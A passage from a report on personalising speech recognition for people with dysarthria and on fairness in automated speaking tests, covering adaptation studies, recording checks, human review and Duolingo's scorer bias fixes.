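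A German case suggests that tests on read sentences give too favourable a picture. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes a speaker whose dysarthria came from a brain disease and who recorded 92 hours of fairy tales. Adapting Whisper with 1.4 hours of these recordings cut its WER from 128% to 15.8% on similar texts, but WER was still 38% on what the speaker said to the app in daily life. With 22.5 hours, WER was 10.7% on similar texts and 16.1% on everyday speech, so the extra recordings helped everyday speech far more than the read test implied.

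With all the read recordings, the WER on everyday speech fell to 7.8%. That figure may be slightly too low, because the reference transcripts came from the user's corrections of the app's output. Any mistake the user left uncorrected would count as correct.

The speaker told the researchers that recording took a lot of effort and long breaks, and would have been impossible anywhere but at home. Other projects have tried to ask for less recording or make it more bearable. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026) measured how quickly errors fall for one person with severe dysarthria after a stroke. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) used scripted "artificial conversations" to keep a Czech speaker engaged through 33 hours of recording. The speaker has severe dysarthria and breathes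 through an opening in the windpipe. Before using these recordings, the researchers trained their model on standard Czech and on speech altered to sound like that of someone with such an opening.

| Study | Speech recorded | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choosing a PEFT Variant* | 3–5 minutes | 29.5% of characters | 22–23% |
| *Choosing a PEFT Variant* | 30 minutes | 29.5% of characters | 14.2% |
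| Huber and colleagues, read speech | 1.4 hours | 128% of words | 15.8% |
| Condado and Lobo, large model | 3.4 hours | 30% of words | 12% |
| Huber and colleagues, read speech | 22.5 hours | 128% of words | 10.7% |
| Nadrchal and colleagues | 33 hours | | half as many character errors |

Each of these studies followed one person, and they differ in language, severity and unit of error, so the rows don't form a single curve. Still, a few minutes of speech gave a useful improvement, and half an hour gave about twice as much. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a captioning project for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, cites earlier work in which most participants reached usable accuracy with three or four minutes of recordings. Strangers can't understand the Czech speaker at all, but even a small version of Whisper ended up recognising the speaker's isolated utterances better than the speaker's assistants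 did on average.

Retraining may not always be necessary. The model in *The Universal Personalizer* (2025) takes a few of the user's recordings and their transcripts as part of its input, along with the new speech. Its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of recordings of impaired speech to teach it to use such examples. A user could replace the examples whenever their voice changed. That would suit people with ALS, whose speech changes over time. Raja and colleagues warn that a model fitted to one person's speech may become less accurate as that speech changes.

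### Headsets and recording checks

Organisations that can't change the model can still improve the audio it receives. Pearson's *Headset Recommendations* (2017), written for the company's automated language tests, advises using headsets with an adjustable microphone arm and spacing candidates apart. For USB headsets, it recommends a microphone that covers 100 to 12,000 hertz. The arm keeps the microphone close to the mouth at a nearly constant distance, and the frequency range includes most of the energy of an "s". The full range helps only if the software keeps it. Whisper, for example, works with 16,000 samples per second, so it can't use anything above 8,000 hertz.

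Pearson tried the headsets in test-like settings but gives no figures for their effect on scores. The best indication of the possible benefit is still the English speaker in MUSCAT whose WER was far lower on the glasses they were wearing than on the microphone array. Schools can buy headsets for their candidates, but if a test requires headsets without supplying them free, candidates at home have to buy their own, including those with cheap laptops.

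An app can also check each recording and refuse the bad ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that a speaking test rejects 3% of headset users and 15% of phone users. Suppose also that 40% of the rejected recordings would have received a wrong score, compared with 10% of the others. For 1,000 users of each device, the results are:

| | Headset | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, score would have been wrong | 12 | 60 |
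| Rejected, score would have been right | 18 | 90 |
| Accepted, score wrong | 97 | 85 |
| Accepted, score right | 873 | 765 |

Without the check, 10.9% of headset users and 14.5% of phone users would get a wrong score. With it, exactly 10% of the scores issued to each group are wrong, so an audit of those scores would show no gap. But phone users are five times as likely as headset users to get no score, and 90 of the 150 phone users the check turned away would have been scored correctly.

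The check can reject speakers of one accent more often than speakers of another, even though it doesn't measure accent. If 80% of accent A's speakers use headsets and 80% of accent B's use phones, the check rejects 5.4% of A and 12.6% of B.

Letting people try again leaves fewer of them without a score, especially if the check runs before the test and explains what is wrong. Someone can close a window or move closer to the microphone, but can't repair the microphone. If two thirds of the rejected headset users and one third of the rejected phone users pass on a second attempt, the share without a score falls to 1% for headset users and 10% for phone users. Both groups are better off, but the ratio between the two shares doubles. To close the rest of the gap, a test company would have to lend equipment or offer a place to take the test. It should also publish rejection rates by group next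 to its error rates.

### Human review, withheld scores and routes without a voice

A company can send a recording to a human marker instead of rejecting it. The marker can use context and experience that the software lacks, and may recognise that a strange "s" comes from the connection. Markers who know the candidate's accent are less likely to repeat the software's mistake. But they can't hear a consonant that the headset didn't transmit, so a new recording would help some of these candidates more.

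The result depends on which answers reach a human marker. Suppose a scorer reports 90% confidence for two groups, but is right 90% of the time for one and 75% for the other. A rule that sends answers to a human when confidence is below 85% would send none of these, so it would miss the extra mistakes in the second group. Withholding scores when confidence is below 85% would fail in the same way. Before using either rule, a company needs to check within each group that the scorer's confidence matches how often it is right. Also sending a random sample of answers to human markers would catch some of the mistakes made with high confidence.

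Candidates can request a review only if the company offers one. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) lists an appeals process for suspected cheating. Its fairness goals do not mention appeals by candidates who think the software misjudged their speech because of their accent or microphone. The goals commit the company to changing and re-evaluating scoring systems that do poorly in evaluations, but the document states that it is not legally binding.

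Withholding a judgment does much less harm in a practice app than in an exam. If the app gives no feedback on a "th" it can't assess reliably, the learner misses one correction, which may have been wrong anyway. In an exam, a withheld judgment can leave an applicant without a certificate before a deadline, so the company owes them a free retake or prompt marking by a person.

Some people need an option that doesn't use their voice. For commands and dictation this could be a keyboard, a switch or eye tracking, and a meeting can have a human captioner. These alternatives have drawbacks. Before building his recogniser, Condado typed what he wanted to say and had a computer read it aloud. This worked for prepared talks, but he types slowly, and most people didn't have the patience to wait during a conversation.

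A speaking test can't measure the speech of someone who has no voice, but a missing speaking score need not count as a failure. According to Duolingo's *Technical Manual* (2025), the company's test reports separate scores for speaking, writing, reading and listening, and the overall score is their average. If Duolingo issued a report without a speaking score, a university that accepted it could in principle judge a candidate with severe dysarthria on the other three.

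### What Duolingo changed

Duolingo is a useful case for judging these remedies. Its researchers reported that its pronunciation scorer marked down Windows users and two language groups. In July 2025, the company wrote that it had responded by balancing the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulating different recording conditions, and adding accented speech with estimated scores. It also began monitoring measures of bias during training. An updated version of the scorer now marks the live test.

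Balancing the number of recordings from each device may help less than it seems to. Human marks for Windows laptop recordings are lower on average, so a scorer can learn to mark down the sound of those laptops even when each device supplies the same number of recordings. To prevent this, Duolingo would also have to balance the marks, so that high and low marks are equally common on each device. It doesn't say whether it did this.

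Simulating recording conditions addresses the problem more directly, because each answer keeps the same mark on good and bad equipment. Training on the estimated scores is riskier, because if they came from a model with the old bias, the new scorer could learn some of it.

Duolingo's account gives no figures from before and after the changes. The manual from the same month describes regular checks for test questions that are unusually hard for people of a particular gender, nationality or age, but its sections on scoring and reliability don't compare scores across devices. They give a correlation of .84 between automated and human marks on speaking tasks, and .94 between the speaking scores of people who took the test twice within a week. Neither number would reveal a device penalty. Someone who takes the test twice on the same cheap laptop can lose the same points both times and still get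 matching scores.

Outsiders know which remedies Duolingo chose but not whether they worked. Comparing average scores by device wouldn't settle the question either, since Duolingo (2025) rightly warns that a difference between groups can reflect real differences in ability as well as bias. The company could answer it by running the old and new scorers on the same recordings and publishing the Windows and language coefficients for both, with margins of error.
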